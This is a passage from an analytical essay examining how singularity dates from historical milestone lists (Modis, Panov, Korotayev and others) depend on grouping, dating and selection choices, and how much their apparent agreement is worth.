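Two compilers working from the same dates can still produce different lists, because each decides what counts as an event, which events to merge and which year to give a change that took decades. Modis described these decisions in more detail than the other compilers did, so his procedure is the easiest to follow.

### From a brainstorming session to 302 dates

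Modis started with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. A logistic curve described them well, but critics objected that the choice of milestones could be biased. He then looked for lists by other people. Searching the Internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of" turned up scores of timelines, many of them classroom assignments, and he kept those he thought complete and credible. He also used lists from books and articles and one from Boyer, for which Modis supplied the dates himself. This gave him twelve sets. He added a thirteenth of his own to cover the twentieth century, bringing the total to 302 dates.

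This only partly answered the critics. Modis says an early compilation had already suggested to him that one law had held since the Big Bang. He then judged which timelines were credible, and he wrote the last list after reading the other twelve.

Only Modis and Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Modis argues that the rest of the twelve answered the same question by deciding what to include. His argument is reasonable for a museum's timeline of the universe, but less so for a chart of human ancestors, which includes a species because someone has found its fossils.

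### How grouping produces regular gaps

Modis reduced 302 dates to 28 canonical milestones by sorting the dates into time bins that are wider further back in time. He set the bin boundaries so that each bin would contain a single cluster of dates, and he dated each milestone by the peak of its cluster.

Suppose an important event happened every hundred years, from 1,500 years ago to 100 years ago, with no acceleration. A compiler sorts these 15 events into buckets that double in width and takes the average date in each.

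| Bucket (years ago) | Events | Average date (years ago) | Gap to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1,599 | 8 | 1,150 | 600 |
| 400–799 | 4 | 550 | 300 |
| 200–399 | 2 | 250 | 150 |
| 100–199 | 1 | 100 | – |

Each gap is now half as long as the one before, and this acceleration comes entirely from the buckets. With a q of 2, the shortcut puts the singularity 150 years after the last milestone. That milestone was 100 years ago, so the singularity is 50 years away.

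Modis's dates, by contrast, did bunch together, and he fitted the buckets to the bunches he saw. He says the choice was "not arbitrary", because it became obvious once he had plotted the dates on ordinary scales with buckets of various sizes. Some kind of logarithmic scale is also hard to avoid when the data cover 15 billion years, since even million-year buckets would put agriculture, printing and the Internet in the same bucket.

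But allowing one cluster per bucket leaves little room for irregular gaps. On average, each of his milestones is about 2.2 times as old as the next. If every bucket covers a factor of 2.2 and holds one milestone, no milestone can be more than about five times as old as its neighbour, however uneven history was. In the finished list, each milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, except in the last pair, 50 and 5 years ago, where the ratio is 10. The grouping did not change those two dates, which come from Modis's own list. The buckets therefore help explain why the curve fits so well over billions of years, but not the year in which it ends.

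In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeated the exercise for human history alone. He sorted 128 dates into buckets of the same kind and got 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. Three of his four lists came from the 2002 study, and the fourth was a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The results were largely compatible with those of 2002, which he found encouraging, but this was to be expected because he used the same kind of buckets and mostly the same lists.

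Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates, a physicist and a chemical engineer each suggested one or two additions to a list he showed them, which he took as tacit approval of the rest. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) describes the choice of milestones as corroborated by world-renowned scientists. But their additions to his list don't show which milestones they would have chosen on their own.

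### Treating every milestone as equally important

Modis's measure of complexity depends on his assumption that all the milestones are equally important. Since he defines importance as the complexity added times the wait until the next milestone, giving every milestone the same importance, I, means that

complexity added = I / gap

With I set at 100, the industrial revolution added 100/125, or 0.8 units, because it came 125 years before modern physics. Modern physics came 50 years before the next milestone and added 2 units. The origin of life came about 2 billion years before the first complex cells and added 0.00000005 units. By this measure, the milestone of around 1950 added more than 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. The formula gives larger values for shorter gaps without measuring complexity, so any events with the same dates would get the same values.

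It also makes a milestone's complexity depend on the date of the next one. Modis had expected the next milestone after the Internet around 2033. When he later decided that AI was that milestone and dated it to 2023, the complexity of the Internet milestone went up, although nothing about the Internet of 1995 had changed.

Modis used Pareto's rule to justify treating milestones as equally important. He argued that a fifth of all milestones account for four fifths of the complexity, so the top milestones have a large average importance and a relatively small spread around it. However, Pareto's rule describes quantities such as wealth, where the largest values differ the most. The richest person in a country may have ten times as much as the twentieth richest. If milestones follow the rule, the few at the top should also be very unequal.

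In his newer, simpler defence, Modis writes that he selected each milestone because it was transformative enough to reshape later development. He says this makes them "broadly comparable in civilizational weight". Selecting milestones this way can guarantee that they all pass some minimum, but some could still exceed it by a factor of a thousand.

Modis counts all milestones equally, even though he says that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is their sum. The milestone of around 1950 contains nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, while the one 139 million years ago contains little besides the first flowering plants. He lists the equal-importance approximation among the sources of error that his margins leave out.

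Korotayev needs the assumption too, because he counts every milestone as one. If compilers accept less important events as they approach the present, the rate he calculates will rise even if equally important events occur at a steady rate.

### Facebook, the Internet and AI

Modis's argument for a slowdown depends on what he accepts as a new milestone. His exponential fit had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and in an update to his forecasts he reported that none had appeared.

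In a 2012 book chapter, which he quotes in his 2025 paper, Modis recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have thought so, or that people a thousand years from now will. Facebook reached 100 million users in 2008, the year for which the exponential fit predicted a milestone. Modis now includes social media, but as part of the AI milestone, which he dates to 2023. If he had made it a separate milestone in 2008, the first of the missing predicted milestones would have appeared on time.

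He argues that he probably hasn't overlooked any recent milestones, because people recognised most milestones immediately, as they did the Internet and AI. He may well be right to leave out Facebook, but the method doesn't determine whether it belongs on the list, and any conclusion about whether history is slowing down depends on that choice.

Compilers also have some choice in how they date events. Modis explained in 2025 that he uses the date when a milestone's impact began to be felt significantly in society, not the date of the first discovery. He therefore dates the Internet to 1995 rather than 1969, when the Arpanet made its first connection. With the previous milestone in 1950 and a q of 2, the 1995 date puts the singularity in 2040, while the 1969 date would have put it in 1988.

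Counting AI as a 2023 event makes the predicted singularity later, although many people see the rise of AI as a sign that it is close. The last gap in the new list runs from 1995 to 2023, which is 28 years. With a q of 2, the singularity moves to 2051, 11 years later than before. The date is later because a list that was converging on 2040 should have had its next event around 2017.

### Choices in the later fits

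Korotayev did not compile either list, but he made choices of his own, starting with which of Kurzweil's charts to analyse. He writes that the events on another chart looked "a bit more convincing" to him than the canonical milestones. He used the canonical milestones because Modis had published all their dates, whereas he could not trace the data behind the other chart. That was a good reason, unrelated to the singularity date he would get.

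The table shows how much his other choices matter. The effects are rough calculations made by repeating his fit, not figures from the literature.

| What Korotayev did | Alternative | Effect on his date |
|---|---|---|
| Began Modis's list with the Milky Way | Begin with the Big Bang | about 3 years earlier |
| Used the middle of each of Panov's date ranges | Use the earliest year in every range, or the latest | 5 years or less |
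| Took 2000 as the present for Modis's ages | Take 2002, when Modis published | 2 years later |
| Assigned each rate to the start of its gap | Assign it to the middle | almost none for Panov's list |
| Ended Panov's list in 1991 | End it in 1950 | about 30 years later |

Most of these choices are harmless. Korotayev notes that assigning the rates to the middle of each gap brings the constant C closer to 1 than to 2 but hardly changes the date. He also suspects that Modis calculated the ages of writing, classical Greece and the Renaissance a few years before 2000 and never adjusted them, but a few years make no difference for these events.

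Korotayev uses the collapse of the communist bloc only to measure the gap after 1950, but that one gap moves the singularity date from about 2057 to 2027.

### One list, two dates

Panov dated the singularity to 2004 and Korotayev dated it to 2027, using essentially the same events. This is the clearest sign of how much the method matters.

Panov numbers the events in order, from the origin of life (0) to the collapse of the communist bloc (19). For any trial value of t\*, he can calculate the time from each event to t\*. If the gaps between events shrink by a constant factor, the logarithm of that time falls on a straight line when plotted against the event's number. He chooses the t\* for which the points best fit a straight line.

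Repeating this with the Russian dates gives a singularity date of about 2006, close to the year he published. The fitted line places event 18 about 46 years before the singularity and event 19 about 17 years before it. Those events happened in 1950 and 1991, which would put the singularity in 1996 and 2008 respectively, and the fitted date falls between the two.

Korotayev ignores the numbers and uses only the lengths of the gaps. On his curve, the time left until the singularity at the start of a gap is a little less than twice the length of the gap. The gap after 1950 lasted 41 years, which puts the singularity about 75 years after 1950, in 2025. Including the earlier gaps moves the result to 2027.

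An unexpectedly long gap affects the two methods' singularity dates differently. Panov's line predicts 29 years between the last two events, but the real gap was 41. His method treats the difference mostly as irregularity, because event 19's position in the sequence implies that the singularity is near. In Korotayev's method, a longer gap means that the singularity is further away.

Applying both methods to both lists shows how much the match between them depends on this choice. Korotayev published the 2027 and 2029 dates. The other figures are new, rough calculations.

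| List | Korotayev's method | Panov's method |
|---|---|---|
| Panov, ending in 1991 | 2027 | about 2006 |
| Panov, ending in 1950 | about 2057 | about 1987 |
| Modis, ending in 1995 | 2029 | about 2017 |

The singularity dates from the two full lists agree to within two years under Korotayev's method but differ by about 11 years under Panov's. They differ by about 22 years under the method of Bellina and colleagues, after correcting for the year from which Modis counted his ages. All three methods are reasonable ways to estimate when the gaps between milestones would shrink to zero, and a forecaster choosing one before seeing the results would have had little reason to prefer Korotayev's.

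Without the 1991 event, the same 19 dates give 1987 by one method and 2057 by the other. Both years fall outside Panov's stated margin of 15 years either way.

### Flexibility without fishing

Choices like these can mislead even honest researchers. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have the problems that come from trying many, if different data would have led them to make different choices in that analysis.

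The choices include how to prepare the data. Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, discusses a study whose researchers could decide which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study. Their analysis was consistent with their general hypothesis, but the hypothesis left the specifics open, so they could settle them in light of the data. FORRT's research methods glossary entry, *Garden of forking paths*, notes that unintentional choices can have the same effect as deliberate manipulation.

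Modis published one grouping of the dates, but he arrived at it by plotting them in several ways and looking for clusters. Different dates would have led him to a different grouping. His general idea, that milestones get closer together, would also have fit many other groupings, so its fit with this one is weak evidence for it.

The problem is less serious for Panov because he did not group events. He chose them using Nazaretyan's criteria for recognising a turning point. For human history he followed the periods of Diakonoff and Kapitza, which he thought suitable because both had tried to view a very long stretch of the past from a single perspective. Following them left him less room to adjust the events, but both men had already found the pattern he was testing for.

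Gelman and Loken mainly discuss experiments that seem to find an effect where there is none. A milestone list has a second problem. Even if its compiler is right that history has accelerated, the resulting date can depend on arbitrary details.

### Whether free choices should scatter the dates

A defender of the two lists can argue that the more freedom the compilers had, the more impressive it is that their dates agree. Neither compiler was aiming at 2030. Panov's own answer was 2004, and Modis preferred a curve with no singularity. On this view, if each man made dozens of arbitrary choices with no target in mind, their errors should have moved the two dates in different directions.

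The premise is correct. Nothing suggests that either man adjusted his list to get a particular year. The conclusion would follow if the choices were random, with each compiler as likely to err in one direction as the other.

Any compiler who has to fit 4 billion years into 20 or 30 entries will merge events that seem close together, and what seems close depends on how long ago they happened. Two events fifty years apart might get separate entries in the twentieth century but be merged in the Stone Age. Most compilers also stop a few years short of the present, and they all choose events from the viewpoint of their own time. Each of these habits makes the gaps between events shrink towards a date in the near future, even if the compiler doesn't intend it.

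The made-up history with one event per century shows how this can happen. The first compiler used buckets that double in width and found a singularity 50 years from now. Suppose a second compiler has a longer record, going back 2,600 years, of the same steady history and prefers buckets that triple in width.

| Bucket (years ago) | Events | Average date (years ago) | Gap to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
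| 900–2,699 | 18 | 1,750 | 1,200 |
| 300–899 | 6 | 550 | 400 |
| 100–299 | 2 | 150 | – |

These gaps shrink by a factor of 3, so the singularity comes 400 / (3 − 1) = 200 years after the last milestone. That milestone was 150 years ago, which again puts the singularity 50 years from now. The two compilers' dates agree to the year, although their lists differ in the number of events, the milestones chosen and the value of q. Neither compiler was aiming at any date, and the history they describe never accelerated.

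The exact match depends on the round numbers in the example. If the first compiler's buckets had started at 150 years instead of 100, the singularity would have fallen today. The date is close to the present in either case because the buckets widen.

Other choices do scatter the dates, as the defender expects. Switching between Panov's and Korotayev's methods, or dropping the 1991 event, moves the result by 12 to 70 years. The habits that compilers share therefore seem to keep the dates within a few decades of the present, while the choices that differ between them spread the dates out within that range. Shared habits can't explain a match as close as two years, but that match disappears when we apply Panov's method to both lists.

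## Which dates are counted as agreeing

Attempts to extrapolate the acceleration of history have produced more than a dozen dates, ranging from 1860 to 2080. People who cite the match between 2027 and 2029 seldom mention the rest. Some of the other dates measure something different and may not belong in the comparison, but the choice of which ones to leave out affects how impressive the match looks.

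### Dates from economic growth and crises

In 1976 the political scientist Rein Taagepera used estimates of world economic output (GDP) to calculate that output would become infinite in 2005. Korotayev and his colleagues later got the same year from newer estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

Johansen and Sornette (2001) give a much later date in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They fitted curves to population, GDP and share prices, and concluded that all three reach a singularity in 2052, give or take 10 years. Their individual fits vary by more than this margin. A simple curve like von Foerster's, fitted to data up to 1998 with an exponent of about 1.9 instead of 1, makes the population infinite in 2078. Adding waves that get shorter by a constant factor as t* approaches gave two solutions, 2056 and 2079, and the first fitted better. The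 Dow Jones index of American shares, extended back to 1790, gave 2068 with the simple curve and 2053 with a more elaborate one.

The 10-year margin comes from refitting the population data with a few points added or removed. Seven of the eight versions gave similar results, but the one with data ending in 1970 did not.

Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to the logarithm of GDP, and curves ending in 2040, 2050 and 2060 all described it quite well. Korotayev's group fitted a hyperbola to GDP itself and got 2005. The same quantity therefore gives dates at least 35 years apart, depending on the curve and on the estimates of past GDP.

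The latest date, 2080 ± 30, appears in the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale's *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008). It is based on the main economic crises of Western civilisation over about 8,000 years and on Panov's rule that the gaps between events shrink by a constant factor, q. For these crises q is only 1.32, so the time from the last crisis to the singularity is about three times the last gap. With Panov's 2.67, it would be about 0.6 times.

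Nottale and the palaeontologist Jean Chaline also applied the rule to the evolution of particular animal groups. The turning points of the dinosaurs converge on a date about 150 million years ago, long before they died out, and those of the rodents converge as much as 60 million years in the future. Sornette's review *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* gives a date about 2 million years in the future for primates, including humans.

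So the rule doesn't automatically lead to the present. The primate series and the milestone lists both lead up to humans, but their singularity dates differ by 2 million years. This is because the last events in the primate series are much further apart, and the time from the last event to the singularity is proportional to the last gap. If gaps shrink by a factor of 1.7, as they roughly do in these series, a last gap of 1.4 million years puts the singularity 2 million years after the last event.

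### The full range

The table lists these dates beside the ones people usually quote. It also includes a result from Sergey Grinchenko. In 2001 he calculated from his own series of turning points in evolution that the singularity had occurred in 1981, and he interpreted the years since then as a period of slowdown.

| Date | Data | Who | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | Coren's 13 transitions | Modis | change is fastest |
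| 1921, or 2025 | phases of history | Adams | thought reaches its limit |
| 1981 | turning points in evolution | Grinchenko | acceleration gives way to slowdown |
| 1990 | canonical milestones | Modis | change is fastest |
| 2004 | Panov's list | Panov | gaps shrink to zero |
| 2005 | world GDP | Taagepera; Korotayev's group | output becomes infinite |
| 2016 | Panov's list | Bellina and colleagues | gaps shrink to zero |
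| 2026 | canonical milestones | Modis (exponential fit) | gaps shrink to zero |
| 2027 | world population | Von Foerster and colleagues | population becomes infinite |
| 2027 | Panov's list | Korotayev | gaps shrink to zero |
| 2029 | canonical milestones | Korotayev | gaps shrink to zero |
| 2038 (printed as 2058) | canonical milestones | Bellina and colleagues | gaps shrink to zero |
| 2040 | computing and general history | Schmidhuber | gaps shrink to zero |
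| 2045 | computing capacity | Kurzweil | machines far surpass human brains |
| 2052 ± 10 | population, GDP, share prices | Johansen and Sornette | abrupt change of regime |
| 2080 ± 30 | economic crises | Nottale | gaps shrink to zero |

### How people have reported the agreement

Nazaretyan wrote that Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist and global historian Graeme Donald Snooks had worked independently and reached a "nearly unanimous" result, with the curve turning vertical around the middle of this century.

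Korotayev checked this claim and found it wrong about all three. Snooks never tried to calculate a singularity date. Kurzweil never fitted a hyperbolic curve to his milestones, because he thought the acceleration was exponential, and his date of 2045 rests mainly on computing power. Only Panov had done what Nazaretyan described, and his date was 2004, almost half a century earlier than the one Nazaretyan reported.

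Korotayev sometimes uses a loose standard of agreement. He writes that his singularity date of 2029 is "not so much different" from Kurzweil's 2045, and then that it is identical to the date Kurzweil has proposed more recently. He explains in a footnote that this later proposal is Kurzweil's forecast of when people will become immortal, which he thinks "still can well be considered as a sort of singularity".

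He also pairs other dates. He describes Adams's alternative date of 2025 as not far at all from 2027, though Adams's first answer was 1921. He calls Panov's 2004 very close to the 2005 date derived from GDP. He also thinks Grinchenko's 1981 fits very well with 1973, when, by his own estimate, the hyperbolic growth of population and GDP began to give way to a slowdown. Each pair looks close on its own, but the dates together range from 1973 to 2045.

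Results with later dates are also said to confirm each other, even when the dates are decades apart. Johansen and Sornette say that their results confirm and extend von Foerster's, although their date is about 25 years later. Nottale says that Johansen and Sornette's results confirm his, although his date is another 28 years later. Von Foerster's 2027 falls outside Nottale's range of 2050 to 2110. Johansen and Sornette mainly mean the shape of the curve, which they can reasonably say they confirmed, but a reader who sees only the word "confirm" will assume that the dates match too.

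Modis is the most tolerant, counting Coren's 1860 as agreeing with his own 1990, if only by luck. Any date since the Middle Ages would agree if a gap of 130 years were acceptable because it is tiny compared with the age of the universe. Modis printed the fit to Coren's list in an appendix, and he reported in a single sentence that other small lists generally gave much poorer agreement when he fitted them one at a time.

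### Why the tolerance has to come first

Suppose ten forecasters each pick a year at random between 1980 and 2080. Two forecasters named in advance have about a 4% chance of picking dates within two years of each other, but the chance that at least one pair among the ten does so is about 86%. Someone who searches a long list of dates for a close match will therefore probably find one, even if the dates are random.

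Korotayev chose two lists, fitted the same curve to both and reported both results, 2027 and 2029, so the calculation doesn't apply to that match. It does apply to the matches he noticed afterwards, such as 2025 with 2027 and 2004 with 2005, and these add almost nothing to his case.

Johansen and Sornette set some limits beforehand on which curves they would accept. Many different curves fitted the Dow Jones index about equally well, so they accepted only those whose waves resembled the ones they had found before earlier stock market crashes. They discarded most of the fits and kept five. But they tightened one of the limits for this study and set no limit for another feature of the waves. They also had no rule for how close the dates from population and share prices had to be to count as agreeing.

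The dates of the major events must also be settled independently of the mathematical analysis. In the review that mentions the primates, Sornette warns that the statistical significance otherwise loses its meaning.

Saying beforehand what should happen on the predicted date is just as important. Kurzweil expects an enormous growth in machine intelligence. David LePoire, who studies the same trends, expects the midpoint of a learning curve, with half of all discoveries still to come. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) describes a theory in which events speed up before the critical date and slow down after it in mirror image. Johansen and Sornette expect an abrupt change of regime, but think it may have begun around 1970, when population growth peaked. If all of these count as the singularity, a breakthrough, a slowdown and a crisis could each confirm the same date.

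### Which dates may fairly be left out

A defender of the 2027 and 2029 match can object that the table mixes different kinds of dates. Modis's 1990 is when change was fastest, whereas Korotayev's 2029 is when a curve fitted to past change becomes infinite. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, about 60 years before the date in von Foerster's formula, so a peak in 1990 and a singularity in 2029 could describe the same history. Kurzweil's date is about computers, and the dates for dinosaurs and rodents are not about human history.

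This is a fair objection, and it removes several of the most distant dates. If we keep only milestone lists extrapolated to the point where the gaps vanish, and exclude Grinchenko's because the method is too different to compare easily, the remaining dates are 2004, 2016, 2026, 2027, 2029, 2038 and 2040. These dates cluster, but the first six come from two lists, Modis's and Panov's. Only Schmidhuber's 2040 has a separate source, and he doubted it himself. Coren's list, treated the same way with the shortcut, gives about 2080.

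The rule also excludes von Foerster's population date, which Korotayev says strengthened his confidence in the result. If a date from a curve fitted to population can count in favor of the milestone dates, then a date from a curve fitted to GDP can count against them, and so can Johansen and Sornette's later date from population. A defender can choose the narrow comparison or the broad one, but has to apply it to the dates that disagree as well as those that agree.

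### What happened after publication

Several of these exercises also made forecasts for the years before the singularity, and some of those years have now passed.

Nottale's series of crises, fitted in 1996, predicted the next one between 1997 and 2000, and he counts the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 as support. The following crises were due in 2015–2020 and 2030–2035. The financial crisis of 2008 fell roughly midway between the 1997–2000 and 2015–2020 periods, and the pandemic recession of 2020 fell just inside the latter. Whether the series has succeeded depends on which of these two events counts as a main crisis.

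His forecast for Arctic sea ice failed more clearly. He again fitted an accelerating curve that ends at a critical date. Although the curve described the data up to 2006 much better than a constant rate of loss did, and correctly predicted the low values of 2007 and 2008, it also implied that the Arctic Ocean would be free of ice by September 2011. More than 4 million square kilometres of ice remained at that time.

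Johansen and Sornette's curve had the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, so the curve was only a few years early. It also put the index at 100,000 in 2026, which would have required the index to grow to two and a half times its 2024 level in about two years. Johansen and Sornette had warned that the extrapolation becomes unreliable close to t*.

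Modis gave dates for individual milestones, so his forecasts should be easy to check. In 2002, counting from 2000, his logistic fit put the next milestone around 2038, and his exponential fit put the next three at about 2013, 2020 and 2023. He later counted from 1995, which moves the logistic date to 2033 and the exponential dates to 2008, 2015 and 2018. In 2020 he reported that the three milestones expected by 2018 had not appeared.

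In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) wrote that the milestones of the exponential pattern were "already overdue", but by his original count the first was not due until 2013. The third was due in the second half of 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. A supporter of the exponential fit could say that ChatGPT matched the predicted date to within a few months, and could count the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 and the vaccines of 2020 as the first two milestones. Modis would surely object that those two are not as important as the Internet. He may be right, but he had not set out a test that would settle the question.

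In the same chapter he used logistic curves to argue that the Internet rush was over. He thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, though he said it would grow again once poorer countries had built the infrastructure. Use is now far above both figures, which is a reason to be cautious about using logistic curves to predict that growth is about to stop.

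### AI as a late addition

In a paper that grew out of a 2021 symposium, Modis reported seeing none of the five milestones that the exponential fit had implied by then. This was one of his two main reasons for thinking that complexity had peaked. In 2025 he added one milestone, the emergence of AI, which he dated to 2023.

Modis deserves some credit for this, because in 2020 he suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But AI came ten years before that date and 15 years before the original one. He had also left the milestone so open that almost any dramatic development of the early 2030s could have fulfilled the forecast. The symposium paper adds a human mission to Mars to the cluster. It also mentions two future milestones that Boyer had proposed without dates, in which humans first devastate other species and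 the environment and then disappear. Modis thought some scientists might find these more plausible for 2033 and 2078 than a singularity.

AI must have entered Modis's 2025 list through the milestones from ChatGPT or through later additions, because his other sources were more than 20 years old. Few people would now deny that AI belongs on such a list, but Modis chose the event and its date after seeing what had happened, and the date affects which of his two curves does better.

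The exponential fit predicted that the next milestone would come about 13 years after 1995, and the logistic fit predicted 38 years. He dated AI to 2023, which is 28 years after 1995 and closer to the logistic forecast. If he had dated it to 2012, when deep learning began to outperform older methods of recognising images, the wait would have been 17 years, closer to the exponential forecast. His rule of dating a milestone by its effect on society favours 2023, but he stated that rule in the same paper that added AI. The exponential fit still does worse overall, because it implied several milestones by 2023 and he counts only one.

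The new milestone also moved the peak. In the 2002 paper, the fastest change came at milestone 27.89 of 28, which Modis converted to 1990. In the 2025 paper, it came at milestone 13.75 of 14. The same conversion, which he doesn't publish, gives about 2016. The peak moved about 26 years later between papers published 23 years apart, and both times it fell shortly before the last event on the list.

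The next milestone is now due between 2050 and 2052, about 29 years after the AI milestone. Modis wrote in 2026 that it will probably consist of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Bioengineering and nanotechnology were part of the cluster he had expected for 2033.

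## How much a second agreeing derivation adds

The less probable a match between 2027 and 2029 would have been if the hyperbolic law were false, the more the match supports the law.

### Comparing explanations

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. A wet street in the morning is strong evidence against a dry night, but it doesn't help decide between rain and a street-cleaning lorry, because either would have left the street wet. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

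The matching dates could have three explanations. Both lists may reflect a real law of acceleration. The dates may be more or less arbitrary and close together by chance. Or the match may be an artefact of how people choose, group and date milestones, which would pull every such list towards the same few decades.

Suppose the probability that the two dates fall within five years of each other is 0.5 under the law, 0.05 under chance and 0.5 under the artefact. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The figure for chance is about right for two years picked at random from a span of 200. The figure for the law is well below 1 because the last few gaps in any list are irregular, so the dates could easily differ by more than five years even if the law is real.

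The match is ten times as likely under the law as under chance (0.5 / 0.05), so it favours the law over chance. It is equally likely under the law and the artefact (0.5 / 0.5), so it doesn't help decide between those two. The table shows how the match changes the probabilities for someone who began by thinking all three explanations equally likely.

| Explanation | Confidence before | Probability of the match | Confidence after |
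|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Chance | 33% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Artefact | 33% | 0.5 | 48% |

The match raises confidence in the law and in the artefact by about 15 percentage points each, and lowers confidence in chance. The rise for the law may feel like confirmation, even though the match doesn't favour the law over the artefact. Someone who began with 20% for the law, 20% for chance and 60% for the artefact would end with 24%, 2% and 73%, so most of the probability lost by chance would go to the artefact.

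The tie depends on giving the artefact a 0.5 chance of producing a match, and that chance could well be lower. The last two events on each list lead us to expect both dates to fall between about 2011 and 2040, and two years picked at random from that range have about a 30% chance of being within five years of each other. With 0.3 instead of 0.5, the match would favour the law over the artefact by five to three. But the law's chance of producing a match should then probably come down too, because the same few gaps determine the dates whether or not the law is real.

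More lists of the same kind wouldn't help much. If a third list also agreed, the ratio of law to chance might grow from 10 to 100, but the ratio of law to artefact would stay at 1.

### Counting overlapping sources

Another way to see the problem is to ask how many independent lists a set of overlapping ones is worth. If n lists give dates whose errors all have the same correlation, r, with one another, then

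effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

An r of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means that they are identical. The formula comes from how averaging reduces variance, a measure of spread. Averaging n unrelated errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by the effective number.

| Number of lists | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
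| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The fifteen lists on Kurzweil's chart would therefore count as about 1.9 lists at an r of 0.5 and 1.2 at an r of 0.8. Modis's and Panov's lists together would count as 1.1 at an r of 0.8. The bottom row is 1/r, the most that any number of lists can count as. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that when sources overlap, the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

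Nobody has measured r for milestone lists. Measuring it would require knowing the true singularity date, calculating the error in each list's date, and checking whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. The true date is unknown, and if the law is false, there isn't one. The values 0.5 and 0.8 therefore only illustrate what different amounts of overlap would imply.

The formula also assumes that every list is equally informative about the singularity date, which is far from true here. Only Modis and Coren supplied recent dates, so the effective number can hardly be above two, even if r is zero.

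### Why averaging keeps a shared error

Each date's error has a part it shares with the other dates and a part of its own. Averaging reduces the individual parts, because some make a date too early and others make it too late, but it leaves the shared part unchanged. If a common habit makes every list's date 30 years too early, the average date from a thousand lists will also be 30 years too early.

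Suppose each date is typically 20 years out and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.8. The average of 15 such dates would typically be about 18 years out, compared with about 5 if the errors were unrelated. A forecaster who wrongly assumed independence would report a margin of error less than a third of what it should be.

Two close dates could share an error of any size, because a shared error doesn't change the gap between them. If a shared error made 2027 and 2029 both 30 years too late, removing it would give 1997 and 1999, which are also two years apart. The closeness of the dates suggests at most that the two lists' separate errors happened to be similar.

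### The effective number of climate models

Climate scientists face a similar problem, but they can use observations to measure how much their models overlap. Research centres around the world have built computer models of the climate, and nearly all the models agree on the broad course of global warming. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, ask how much confidence this agreement justifies. Running one model 30 times would produce the same answer 30 times, however bad the model was. Different centres also share code, and even when they rewrite it, they often keep the same methods.

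Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a group of 24 climate models was equivalent to. They compared each model's simulation of the 1979–1999 climate with observations and mapped the errors for 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature. Two models that are wrong in the same places and in the same direction provide less information than two with unrelated errors.

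The error maps had a lot in common. For rainfall, the models' correlations with the group's average error ranged from 52% for the least typical model to 81% for the most typical. Pennell and Reichler subtracted this common pattern, looked for overlap in what was left, and found that the 24 models amounted to about 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. When they kept the common pattern in, one of the methods gave only three to four.

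The lower estimate is the better comparison for milestone lists, because an error common to all the lists would shift all their dates together. Pennell and Reichler also found that the most similar pairs of models came from the same centre or shared code, but that this didn't account for all the overlap. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, report that the dependence due to shared code has since increased.

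The average of all the models still generally performs better than any single one, according to the climate science blog RealClimate (2018). But Annan and Hargreaves point out that the average does not keep getting closer to the real climate as the number of models grows, because a persistent error remains.

Annan and Hargreaves are also sceptical of effective numbers. If eight models were independent, and each was as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all eight would be wrong in the same direction would be 1 in 128. We could then be about 99% sure that the true warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide lies within the range of the models' estimates, 2.1 to 4.4 °C. They find such confidence unrealistic, given the limitations that all climate models share. Reducing 24 models to eight allows for some of the overlap but doesn't make the remaining eight unbiased.

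Even if two singularity dates were fully independent and each was as likely to be too early as too late, both would be wrong in the same direction half the time. The true date would then lie outside the interval between them.

Milestone lists are also in a weaker position than climate models because nobody can check a singularity date against measurements. Scientists can check each climate model this way, so they don't have to rely on agreement alone.

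### When a repeated result is new evidence

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued for trusting results on which different models agree. Every model simplifies nature and is therefore partly false. But if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers have since proposed several definitions of "independent".

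William Wimsatt defines independent methods as ones that fail for unrelated reasons. If two such methods each have a one-in-four chance of misleading us, both will mislead us only one time in 16. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* instead calls two results independent with regard to a hypothesis if each would support it just as strongly whether or not we knew the other.

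One way to satisfy Fitelson's definition is for the hypothesis to account for the whole connection between the results. Suppose two strangers each report that a car ran a red light. Once we know whether it did, one report doesn't help us predict the other. Elliott Sober had analysed this kind of case in a 1989 paper on independent evidence about a common cause.

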